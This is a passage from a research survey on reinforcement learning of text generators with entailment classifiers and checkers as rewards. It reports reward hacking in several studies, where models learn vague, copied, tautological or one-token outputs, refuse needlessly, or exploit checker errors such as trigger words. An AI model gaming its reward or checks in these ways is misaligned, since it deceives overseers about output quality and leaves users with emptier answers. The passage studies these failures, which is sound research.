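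Liu, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms*, tested whether generators trained on Logic2Text follow the logical form or repeat patterns common in the training data. Many forms in the dataset pick out the game with the highest attendance, so a generator may learn to write "the highest attendance" whenever a form contains a maximum and an attendance column. The researchers wrote 809 altered forms with rarer combinations. One gives the attendance at the game with the highest score as 5,032, but GPT-2 wrote that the highest attendance was 5,032.

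That sentence is wrong, but it has a word for the maximum and the right number. BLEC's rules for Logic2Text don't check whether the sentence applies the operation to the right column, so Liu and colleagues added this to a stricter version, BLEC\*. They also checked 100 sentences by hand for each system and test set, and report the percentage consistent with the logical form:

| System | BLEC, ordinary forms | BLEC, altered forms | Human, ordinary | Human, altered |
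|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnowBall | 85.35 | 82.94 | 77 | 52 |
| T5 | 88.00 | 70.58 | 83 | 41 |
| T5 with Liu and colleagues' method | 89.93 | 72.68 | 84 | 71 |

On the altered forms, SnowBall's BLEC score fell by less than three points, while its human score fell by 25. Its BLEC\* score fell from 72.89 to 51.92, a drop much closer to the human one. BLEC also scored SnowBall about ten points above the improved T5 on these forms, although people scored it 19 points lower. BLEC had tracked human labels moderately well across SnowBall's own samples, but it failed on the altered forms, which were chosen to expose its weakness.

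SnowBall did better on the altered forms than plain T5 or GPT-2, which scored 41 and 31. Training on altered expressions may have made it less reliant on familiar patterns. We can't confirm this from the comparison, because the systems start from different language models and Liu and colleagues had to run SnowBall with smaller batches and fewer candidates to fit their hardware.

Their own method also trains on altered forms, but a program, not a generator, produces the sentences by making the same column-name replacement in the form and its human-written sentence. If "attendance" becomes "assist" in both, the pair still matches. A second change restricts which parts of the form the model can relate to each other, so that it connects an operation with its own column. For T5, the new data alone raised BLEC\* on altered forms from 41.78 to 47.84, and both changes together raised it to 59.58.

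The sentences made this way can be awkward. When Liu and colleagues moved from human-written data to altered data alone, BLEC\* on the ordinary test set rose from 71.61 to 83.42 and BLEU fell from 30.41 to 27.19. Shu and colleagues noticed a similar drawback, but Liu and colleagues' system has no learned evaluator, so the altered data alone could cause it.

### Later systems check their labels

Joint training has become much more common since 2021, mostly in mathematics, programming and question answering. The newer systems can usually check the kind of labels that SnowBall assumed.

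The most similar method, *SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), also works on SQL. One model writes a question for a new SQL query, and a second model translates the question back into SQL. A database then runs both queries, and the first model trains on the pair only if the results agree. If the generator ignored the change to ASC in the medal query and asked about the most golds, its question would translate back into a query that returns Canada. The ASC query returns Colombia, so the pair would be dropped. An incorrect question about the fewest bronze medals would still pass, because Colombia also has the fewest of those. Even so, human judges found that the number of generated questions consistent with their queries rose from 113 to 187 out of 200.

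Zhang and colleagues also tried SPIN, an existing method that treats everything an opponent model writes as wrong, although many of the opponent's SQL queries were correct. On BIRD, a difficult set of database questions, SPIN cut the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 40.6% to 21.0%, while the version with executed checks reached 54.0%. The researchers attribute the drop both to the false labels and to SPIN creating no new questions.

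In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the generator has the opposite role from SnowBall's. It is trained to write unsupported answers that the detector has difficulty recognising, in order to improve the detector. The detector judges each answer ten times. The generator's reward is 0.7 if the detector catches the error three times, but zero if the detector never catches it, because an error that the detector always misses may be too hard to learn from.

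The generator can earn this reward by writing a correct answer, which the detector will rarely flag. The system would then label a correct answer as a hallucination, the same failure that occurs in SnowBall when the generator ignores an alteration. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the known right answer is missing or the text introduces a name that is not in the source. They also penalise refusals and empty answers. In a hand check of ten examples per version, nine were real hallucinations with these safeguards, and none were when the test for a missing answer or a new name was removed.

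*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had to judge mathematical proofs without a simple test of correctness. It started with proofs that experts had scored. In later rounds, the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the errors it reported were real. A proof received a low score only if enough of these reports were confirmed, and full marks only if no analysis found a real error. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. This procedure replaced human scoring in the last two rounds, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. SnowBall gives each label one pass and has no comparable check.

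Some systems still train without true labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats a model's most frequent answer as provisionally correct, and a verifier tries to remove cases where the model keeps making the same mistake. The verifier learns from those same provisional answers, so clustered errors affect it too, in another form.

Training can be unstable even when the answers are known. *RL Tango* (2025) rewards a verifier for correctly judging whether a solution reaches the known answer. Most early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect. *RL Tango* prevented this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions. SnowBall avoids this particular problem because crossing always produces as many positives as negatives.

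### What updating the judge adds

SnowBall's results don't separate the benefit of retraining the evaluator from the benefit of more data. Several later experiments isolate the effect of retraining by running the same system with a frozen evaluator.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) trained small language models on mathematics with a reward model that compares each solution with a reference answer. When the reward model was frozen, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, even though its rewards rose almost to the maximum. When the reward model was updated at every step, accuracy rose to 58.0%. The updates used solutions that a strict program had confirmed as correct, along with altered versions of them that the same program had rejected.

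The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed at about 89.7%, so it didn't become a better judge in general. More likely, the updates fixed specific weaknesses as the generator began to exploit them. Joint training beat the strict program alone by only 0.5 points. When a reliable program exists, joint training may help mostly by making a learned judge safe to use.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that freezing the verifier lowered results on all five of its benchmarks, and that the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved. In *V1* (2026), a code verifier did better when trained on the generator's current solutions than on solutions collected beforehand. Both results support SnowBall's design, in which the evaluator receives new sentences in every round.

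The detector keeps improving only if the generator changes too. When Yang and colleagues trained a detector for two rounds on answers from a frozen generator, the detector's average score on 11 fact-checking tasks rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round, then fell to 73.6 in the second. When the generator was also trained, the detector reached 83.8 and then 84.4.

They also tested their detector on texts written from structured data, although its self-play used only question answering. A version that reasons before answering improved its F1 score from 72.2 to 81.4 over three rounds of self-play. But a version trained on human labels, without reasoning, already scored 91.5, and a round of self-play left that score unchanged.

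## What is lost when entailment is rewarded?

A classifier can judge every sentence correctly and still make a generator worse, because an entailed sentence isn't necessarily worth reading. The medal table entails "Canada obtained 3 gold medals, one more than Mexico", but also "Canada obtained more gold medals than Mexico", "Canada obtained a gold medal" and "Some country obtained a medal". Each sentence follows from the one before, so it is at least as likely to be true. A generator that sometimes gets numbers wrong can therefore raise its average reward by writing vaguer sentences, without getting any better at reading tables.

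Grammar is at risk too, because an entailment reward does not directly depend on it. LogicNLG's medium model lost 30% of its BLEU-3 score under reinforcement learning, and SnowBall's sentences became less natural.

### A one-word output that passed

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, trained a small generator to read a photo caption and write a sentence that the caption entails. They used 50,000 of Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs, chosen so that the human-written sentences had an average entailment probability of only 50%. The generator had to do better than its training data, so Guo and colleagues trained it on a sum of three rewards:

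$$r(Y) = r_{\text{entailment}}(Y) + r_{\text{language model}}(Y) + r_{\text{BLEU}}(Y)$$

The reward combined three terms, each with a weight of 1. These were an entailment classifier's score, the log-likelihood GPT-2 gives the sentence (as a measure of good English), and BLEU against the caption (to avoid trivial outputs).

The method, soft Q-learning, trains the generator so that its raw score for each possible next word predicts the finished sentence's reward. The full version uses the final reward directly at every word. A simpler version passes the reward back one word at a time, through the generator's own estimates. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a separate GPT-2 model predicts the generated text, and diversity is the entropy of the words used.

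| Training | Entailed (%) | Perplexity | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80.2 | 5.5 | 5.42 |
| Maximum likelihood and policy gradient | 94.1 | 6.3 | 5.20 |
| Soft Q-learning, full | 96.2 | 8.4 | 5.58 |
| Soft Q-learning, one step | 94.8 | 214.4 | 0.00 |

The one-step version produced the same single token for every caption, and the classifier classified it as entailed 94.8% of the time. The two rewards for language quality did not prevent this. Ranking by entailment rate alone would have placed this generator above the one trained with policy gradients.

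The full version produced real sentences, but many of them contained little detail. For a caption about a young woman celebrating a strike at a bowling game, it produced "a young woman is present". For one about a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, it produced "a man is playing music". Both sentences are true but omit most of the caption's content.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a generator to find sentences that a classifier would accept as entailed by any premise. One result was "the person saint-pierre-et-saint-paul is saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which the classifier accepted for 97.4% of the test premises. It's hard to call these classifications wrong, since every premise entails a tautology.

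### Mixed losses and added rewards

The oldest restraint is to keep some maximum-likelihood training in the loss. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, used this on WikiBio and WebNLG. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the share of reinforcement learning. The reward came from PARENT, a score that Dhingra and colleagues designed for divergent references. PARENT involves no classifier. It checks whether the words and phrases of a text occur in the table or the reference, and whether the text includes the parts of the reference that the table supports.

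Rebuffel and colleagues first tried $\gamma = 0.9987$, a value taken from earlier work on summarisation that weights the reinforcement loss about 770 times as heavily as the likelihood loss. PARENT scores rose a lot, but fluency collapsed and BLEU fell to less than half that of earlier models. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a ratio of nine to one, both scores improved. On WebNLG, their LSTM (an older type of neural network) improved from 54.9 to 63.2 on BLEU and from 69.7 to 71.3 on PARENT's combined score. On WikiBio, people rated 94% of the trained model's sentences fluent or mostly fluent, compared with 91.7% of the human references.

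In this data-to-text case, rewarding faithfulness did not reduce fluency. But PARENT, much like BLEU, gives credit for matching the reference, so the two scores were likely to rise together. An entailment classifier's output has no such link to human wording.

The likelihood loss also matters at the start of training. Guo and colleagues trained generators on E2E restaurant descriptions with BLEU as the reward. Policy gradient without maximum-likelihood training scored 0, because a generator that starts out producing random words almost never produces text that earns a reward. Starting from a maximum-likelihood model gave 42.3, slightly above the 41.8 from maximum likelihood alone.

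Another restraint is to reward the missing qualities directly, as Guo and colleagues did. With a fixed sum of rewards, a gain in one score can offset a loss in another. Suppose one text scores 1.0 for entailment and 0.2 for coverage, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.1, although it leaves out most of the content. *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021) alternates between an NLI reward and a coverage reward from one training batch to the next, so it doesn't need to choose weights. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) uses the hypervolume, the size of the box between a text's scores and a worst possible point. With zero as the worst point, the first text gets 0.2 and the second, more balanced text gets 0.3. The paper applied this method to consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency, and got better overall scores and a more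 even balance than GRPO.

A model can also exploit each added reward. Copying the source gives the highest BLEU against the source, and shorter texts get a higher log-likelihood when it is summed over words.

### What the KL penalty restrains

With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(Y,T) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(Y \mid T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid T)} \,\right]$$

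If training makes a sentence 100 times as probable as it was in the starting model, the penalty for writing it is $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. Making broken grammar likely therefore incurs a large penalty, because a model trained on human text gives it a very low probability, while making a short, dull, true sentence likely incurs a small one.

The weight traces a curve between the reward and the starting model's habits. As an invented example, suppose half of a generator's sentences restate a cell and 95% of those are true, while the other half state a sum and only 20% of those are true. A perfect classifier gives a reward of 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The best possible generator under the penalty multiplies each sentence's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, which gives:

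| KL weight $\beta$ | True sentences | All sums | True sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 33.8% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 24.4% | 15.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 17.8% | 17.3% |

The text becomes more monotonous, with sums falling from half of the sentences to under a fifth. But true sums become more common, because in this ideal case rewarding entailment removes only false sentences and makes every true sentence more common by the same factor.

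In practice, a gradient update for a rejected sum also lowers the probability of similar sums, including true ones. Many systems also use the classifier's probability as the reward, and that probability is usually higher for a vague true sentence than for a detailed true one.

### Summaries trained on an NLI reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe the curve in the most detail in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained models on XSum, a dataset for summarising BBC news articles in one sentence. The reference summaries are the articles' own opening sentences, and earlier researchers had found that the rest of the article entails only about 20% of them. Maximum-likelihood training on XSum therefore teaches a model to add unsupported details, as it does on WikiBio.

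An NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters took the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. This avoids the assumption behind Pasunuru and Bansal's reward, which compared a generated summary with a human one. For an article $X$, the total reward for a summary is

$$(1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{NLI}}(\text{entailed} \mid X, Y) + \alpha \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)}{p_\theta(Y \mid X)}$$

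The second term is a KL penalty, and a higher $\alpha$ makes it stronger. Solving for the best generator, as in the medal example, gives

$$p^*(Y \mid X) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)\; p_{\text{NLI}}(\text{entailed} \mid X, Y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Roit and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which raise the classifier's probability to the fourth and ninth powers. If a vague but true summary has a probability of 0.99 and a detailed true one has 0.90, the vague one gains on the detailed one by a factor of about 1.5 at the fourth power and 2.4 at the ninth. So the reward favours vagueness even when both summaries are true, and weakening the penalty strengthens the effect.

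The table shows the results for the largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words with the reference. Three people judged each of 100 summaries, answering yes or no to each question.

| Training | Classifier accepts (%) | ROUGE-1 | Words also in article (%) | Length (tokens) | People: supported (%) | People: salient (%) | People: concise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
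| Maximum likelihood | 63.9 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Maximum likelihood, accepted references only | 74.5 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| NLI reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| NLI reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The classifier that scored the summaries also supplied the reward, so the human judgments are better evidence. People accepted far fewer summaries than the classifier did, but their judgments showed almost the same gain from maximum likelihood to the weaker penalty, 29 points compared with the classifier's 31. People also found 98.7% of the summaries produced with the weaker penalty comprehensible, compared with 99.0% for maximum likelihood, so the reward did not visibly harm the language.

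The two reward-trained models also differed in how randomly they sampled words, so the table doesn't isolate the KL penalty. Roit and colleagues varied the two settings separately on XSum's validation data. A weaker penalty raised the acceptance rate, lowered ROUGE, made the summaries shorter and increased the share of words taken from the article. More random sampling also raised acceptance and lowered ROUGE. The average length of copied passages rose only slightly, so the models reused the article's vocabulary more than its sentences.

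Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the $\alpha = 0.2$ model in which the classifier's decision on a summary changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases, the new summary omitted a detail such as a place or a time. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth".

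So the generator did move towards weaker claims, yet people found the summaries more salient and more concise. The likely explanation is that models trained on XSum learn to add details the articles don't contain, and can improve by leaving them out. XSum's human references scored only 62.6% for salience and 30.3% for conciseness. The lower ROUGE score doesn't prove that the summaries are worse, because ROUGE measures similarity to those references. On a dataset of Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94.1% of summaries, the reward raised acceptance to 99.4%, while average length fell only from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens and ROUGE-1 barely changed.

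With the same settings, the KL penalty did not stop the smallest of the study's three T5 models (220 million parameters) from writing summaries about half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better with a larger starting model because that model gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries. If so, a KL penalty preserves only those qualities that the starting model's probabilities already favor.

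### When the cheapest true sentence is a copy

Recent models write well before reinforcement learning begins, so broken language is less of a danger, and the losses now tend to be in content. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied these losses in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward $R$ is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model accepts as supported by the passages.

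Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages. Every other sentence is authored. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, $n_c$ copied and $n_a$ authored, and the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied ones and $s_a$ of the authored ones. With $\rho = n_c/n$ for the copied share,

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

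If copied sentences pass more often, a model can raise its reward by copying more, even if the sentences it writes itself become no more reliable. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, answered the ASQA question set, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. The reward is therefore $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of sentences that are copied.

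In a set of 131,087 sentences that people had labelled, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The checker is therefore correct to accept copied sentences more often, which is why rewarding entailment favours copying.

The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise $R$ and tested it on ASQA. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The vacuous share is the fraction of accepted authored sentences that are vacuous. The last column shows how many of the correct short answers appear in the text.

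| Training | Reward | Copied words (%) | Length (words) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
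| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO, with no KL penalty, nearly reached the maximum reward. Copying almost doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Copying can't explain the whole rise in reward, because at the original rates even a fully copied answer would average 95.8. The rest presumably comes from short answers making fewer risky claims.

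Llama 3.1-8B, by contrast, copied hardly anything under plain GRPO and wrote sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but the share of correct short answers contained in its output fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. These sentences are good English, so a fluency reward would not have penalized them.

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger penalty weight $\beta$ would not fix this. At any $\beta$ above zero, the best generator under the penalty still favours whatever raises $R$, so a stronger penalty reduces both the shortcut and the gain in reward.

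The copy penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c - s_a$, measured on the model's answers to training questions, so that copying would bring no advantage. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Across all models and question sets, a language-model judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty. The checker had evidently accepted many sentences that wrongly said the answer was missing, so this shortcut, unlike copying, relied on the checker's mistakes.

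DPO has no running reward to exploit, but it still increased copying, even when the preferred and rejected answers in each pair copied almost equally. The checker accepts authored sentences more often when they stay close to the passages' wording, so training the model to prefer accepted answers moves it towards that wording.

### Credit for each sentence

GRPO adds to the problem by giving every word in an answer the same advantage, so it makes copied sentences in high-scoring answers more probable and good original sentences in low-scoring answers less probable. In samples from the untrained models, the training signal hardly distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. Among the sentences that a GRPO update would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more probable, compared with 75.5% of the original ones that were supported and not vacuous.

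Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. With $g$ for the checker's probability, $P$ for the passages and $q$ for the question, sentence $s$ earns

$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[\text{copied share} < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{1}[g(s,q) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln g(s,P)}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

The first factor removes credit for copying and the second for vacuous sentences. The third gives no credit for probabilities up to 0.5, then about 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and full credit at 1.

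The method then turns each credit into an advantage with GRPO's formula, but the group is all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for the same question. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence has the lowest possible credit, so its advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group has a higher credit. In one of the paper's examples, the checker accepts all three sentences of an answer, but one is copied and one is vacuous. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.5, while ASC gives the copied and vacuous sentences −1.0 and the other sentence +1.0.

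These results are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five question sets, three of which were not used in training. All the trained versions include a KL penalty. Gemma-4-31B judged the errors, and a second checker counted the supported sentences; neither was used in training.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Length (words) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) |
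|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 97 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 83 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| The same with a copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 29 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Support scored by sentence | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 92 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 109 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty looks best on error rate alone because the model trained with it refused four in five questions and so made few mistakes. ASC reduced errors while the model wrote more sentences of its own. Scoring support by sentence without the tests for copying and vacuity increased copying, so finer-grained credit is not enough if it still rewards copying.

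Across four models and five question sets, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. Human checkers also found a drop in errors, but a smaller one. They checked one authored sentence per answer from Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after. That is a drop of about a quarter, compared with 38% in Gemma's figures for the same question set.

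Whole answers improved less clearly. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained models' answers, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and the rest were ties. The ordinary reward with a KL penalty did worse, with a win rate of about 43.5% against the untrained models under both judges. The comparison is limited because each baseline had only one training run and a close paraphrase counts as authored. But ASC produced slightly fewer near-copies than the untrained models in most settings, so it doesn't seem to have learned to disguise its copying.

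### The same shortcut with tables

Roit and colleagues trained on news articles and Reddit posts, and Pham and colleagues on retrieved passages. Neither study used tables, and a generator can't copy sentences from a table that contains none. The nearest equivalent would be to restate single cells. This is an inference from the text experiments, not a result, but the arithmetic carries over. With $\rho$ as the share of sentences that restate a cell, and $s_r$ and $s_i$ as the shares of restatements and inferences that the classifier accepts,

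$$R = s_i + \rho\,(s_r - s_i)$$

In the invented medal example, 95% of restatements and 20% of sums were true, so the slope is 0.75, nearly seven times Qwen's 0.111 on ASQA. For a generator that is bad at arithmetic, the incentive to avoid sums would be much stronger than Qwen's incentive to avoid writing its own sentences. "Canada has got 3 gold medals" would correspond to the copied sentence, and "Several nations won medals" to the vacuous one.

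Tests like those in ASC seem possible for tables. A program could withhold credit from a sentence that it can confirm by looking up one cell. It could also withhold credit from a sentence that the classifier still accepts when given only the table's title and column names.

Whether to use such tests depends on the task. LogicNLG requires inferences, so restating cells would defeat its purpose. WebNLG requires every fact to be restated, so the danger is omission. Biographies fall in between. Rebuffel and colleagues' WikiBio model used slightly more words from its tables than before, 9.9 instead of 9.3 in its shorter texts. This is hardly a fault in a sentence meant to state someone's dates and occupation.

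### Is the trade-off necessary?

A sentence can be fluent, informative and entailed by the table, as in "Canada obtained 3 gold medals, one more than Mexico". But a generator of limited skill faces a trade-off between truth and content, because detailed sentences and sums give it more chances to be wrong. Only greater skill can remove this trade-off. In the invented example, if 95% of the sums were also true, the two kinds of sentence would remain equally common at every setting of the KL penalty.

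Most of the damage in these experiments was larger than that and came from the objective. Before GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B wrote 74-word answers, and the checker accepted 87% of their sentences. GRPO cut the answers to 14 words because the reward did not depend on what they left out. When Pham and colleagues changed which sentences earned credit, the same model made fewer errors and wrote more. Roit and colleagues' human ratings for support, salience and conciseness also rose together, although XSum's poor references made that easier. LogicNLG's loss of fluency is weaker evidence for either view because its reward came from a parser that was right only 60% of the time.

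Even a more complete objective still preserves only the qualities it includes. ASC does not reward refusals, so models trained with it refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. On 181 questions that the untrained model had rightly declined but the ASC model answered, the ASC model's answer won only 32% of comparisons with the refusal.

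## How do the classifier's mistakes reach the generator?

In the earlier example, the classifier judged all four medal sentences correctly. Suppose it instead rejects the true sentence "Colombia has 4 medals in total" and accepts the false sentence "Canada obtained the most medals".

| Generated sentence | Entailed? | Advantage, correct verdicts | Advantage, two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada obtained the most gold medals | yes | +1 | +1 |
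| Colombia has 4 medals in total | yes | +1 | −1 |
| Canada obtained the most medals | no | −1 | +1 |
| Mexico has 4 medals in total | no | −1 | −1 |

GRPO now makes a false sentence more probable and a true one less probable. The update raises the probability of both "gold" and "medals" instead of favouring "gold", so the generator learns only to write more sentences that begin "Canada obtained the most". Both sums become less probable, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

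Filtering would keep one true sentence and one false one. Preference training could pair each accepted sentence with each rejected one, which gives four pairs. One pair would rank a true sentence above a false one, one would do the reverse, one would compare two true sentences, and one would compare two false sentences.

In a single batch, the classifier's mistakes could be due to chance. Over a long training run, their effect on the generator depends on whether they are spread evenly across all kinds of sentences.

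### Errors that fall evenly

Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier accepts an entailed sentence, and $b$ the probability that it rejects one that is not entailed. Suppose both rates are the same for every sentence, as if the classifier tossed a weighted coin each time. If a share $P$ of the generator's sentences is entailed, the expected reward is

$$aP + (1-b)(1-P) = (1-b) + (a+b-1)\,P$$

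The term $1-b$ is the same whatever the generator writes, so a baseline removes it. The rest rises with $P$ as long as $a+b$ is above 1, so the best possible generator still writes only entailed sentences, and the classifier's errors only weaken the signal. If both rates are 65%, the signal is 0.3 times its full size. If both are 50%, the signal disappears, and if both are lower, training favours false sentences.

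Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this formula on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO without a KL penalty, and randomly flipped a test program's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False acceptance | False rejection | $a+b-1$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
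| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $a+b-1$ determined whether the model improved, as the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues argue that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final performance. However, they stopped training after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

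False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same signal strength. One likely reason is that most programs were incorrect at the start. If 12.8% of them are correct, a checker that accepts every correct program and 70% of the incorrect ones gives only 17% of its rewards to correct programs. A checker that rejects 70% of the correct programs and all the incorrect ones gives few rewards, but they all go to correct programs.

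A KL penalty turns the delay into a permanent loss, because the classifier's errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. In the invented medal example from the last section, training with a KL weight of 0.5 raised the share of true sentences from 57.5% to 90.9%. If the classifier is right on only 65% of true sentences and 65% of false ones, the best generator under the same penalty reaches only 71.1%. Reducing the weight to 0.15 would restore the 90.9%, because it would shrink the penalty by the same factor as the reward signal.

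### Errors that cluster

A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same table and sentence, and it tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences.

Here is another invented example. A generator writes comparisons 90% of the time, and 60% of them are true. The other 10% of its sentences are sums, of which 20% are true. The reward is the classifier's probability of entailment, which is 0.90 for true comparisons, 0.10 for false ones and 0.95 for every sum, right or wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier is right about 92% of the generator's sentences. The best generator at each KL weight is then:

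| KL weight $\beta$ | Average reward | Sums | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 10% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 15% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 19% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 69% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 96% | 23% |

As the penalty weakens, training first removes the false comparisons, which is useful. After that, the only way to raise the reward is to replace true comparisons, which score 0.90, with sums, which score 0.95. The reward keeps rising while the text becomes less true than it was before training. The classifier never changes, but its accuracy on the generator's output falls from 92% to 23%.

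Yes-or-no rewards would limit the damage in this ideal case. True comparisons and true sums would both receive a reward of 1, so neither could displace the other, and 87.5% of sentences would be true under a very weak penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that real training, however, takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share, so a reward for one sentence also affects others. The paper finds that this sharing can suppress the exploitation of a checker's errors as well as amplify it.

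Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested clustered errors by training two language models to add and subtract decimals, with specific mistakes built into an otherwise correct checker. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, the models quickly learned to produce such answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all of their wrong answers, and accuracy stopped improving.

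Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models kept doing the arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python", they imitated computer code and output an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the outputs in which each word tends to appear. Rewarding a word does limited harm if outputs containing it are usually better than average. Accuracy collapses if those outputs are usually worse and are common enough at the start for training to reinforce them.

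An average error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating. If a table gives Mexico 6 medals, a classifier that accepts "Mexico has 7 medals" but rejects "Mexico has 5 medals" could have the same effect.

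Clustered false rejections were less harmful in these experiments. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, where it could still do the arithmetic. With table descriptions, avoiding the rejections may itself make the output worse, because a generator whose sums are always rejected can avoid the penalty by never adding anything up.

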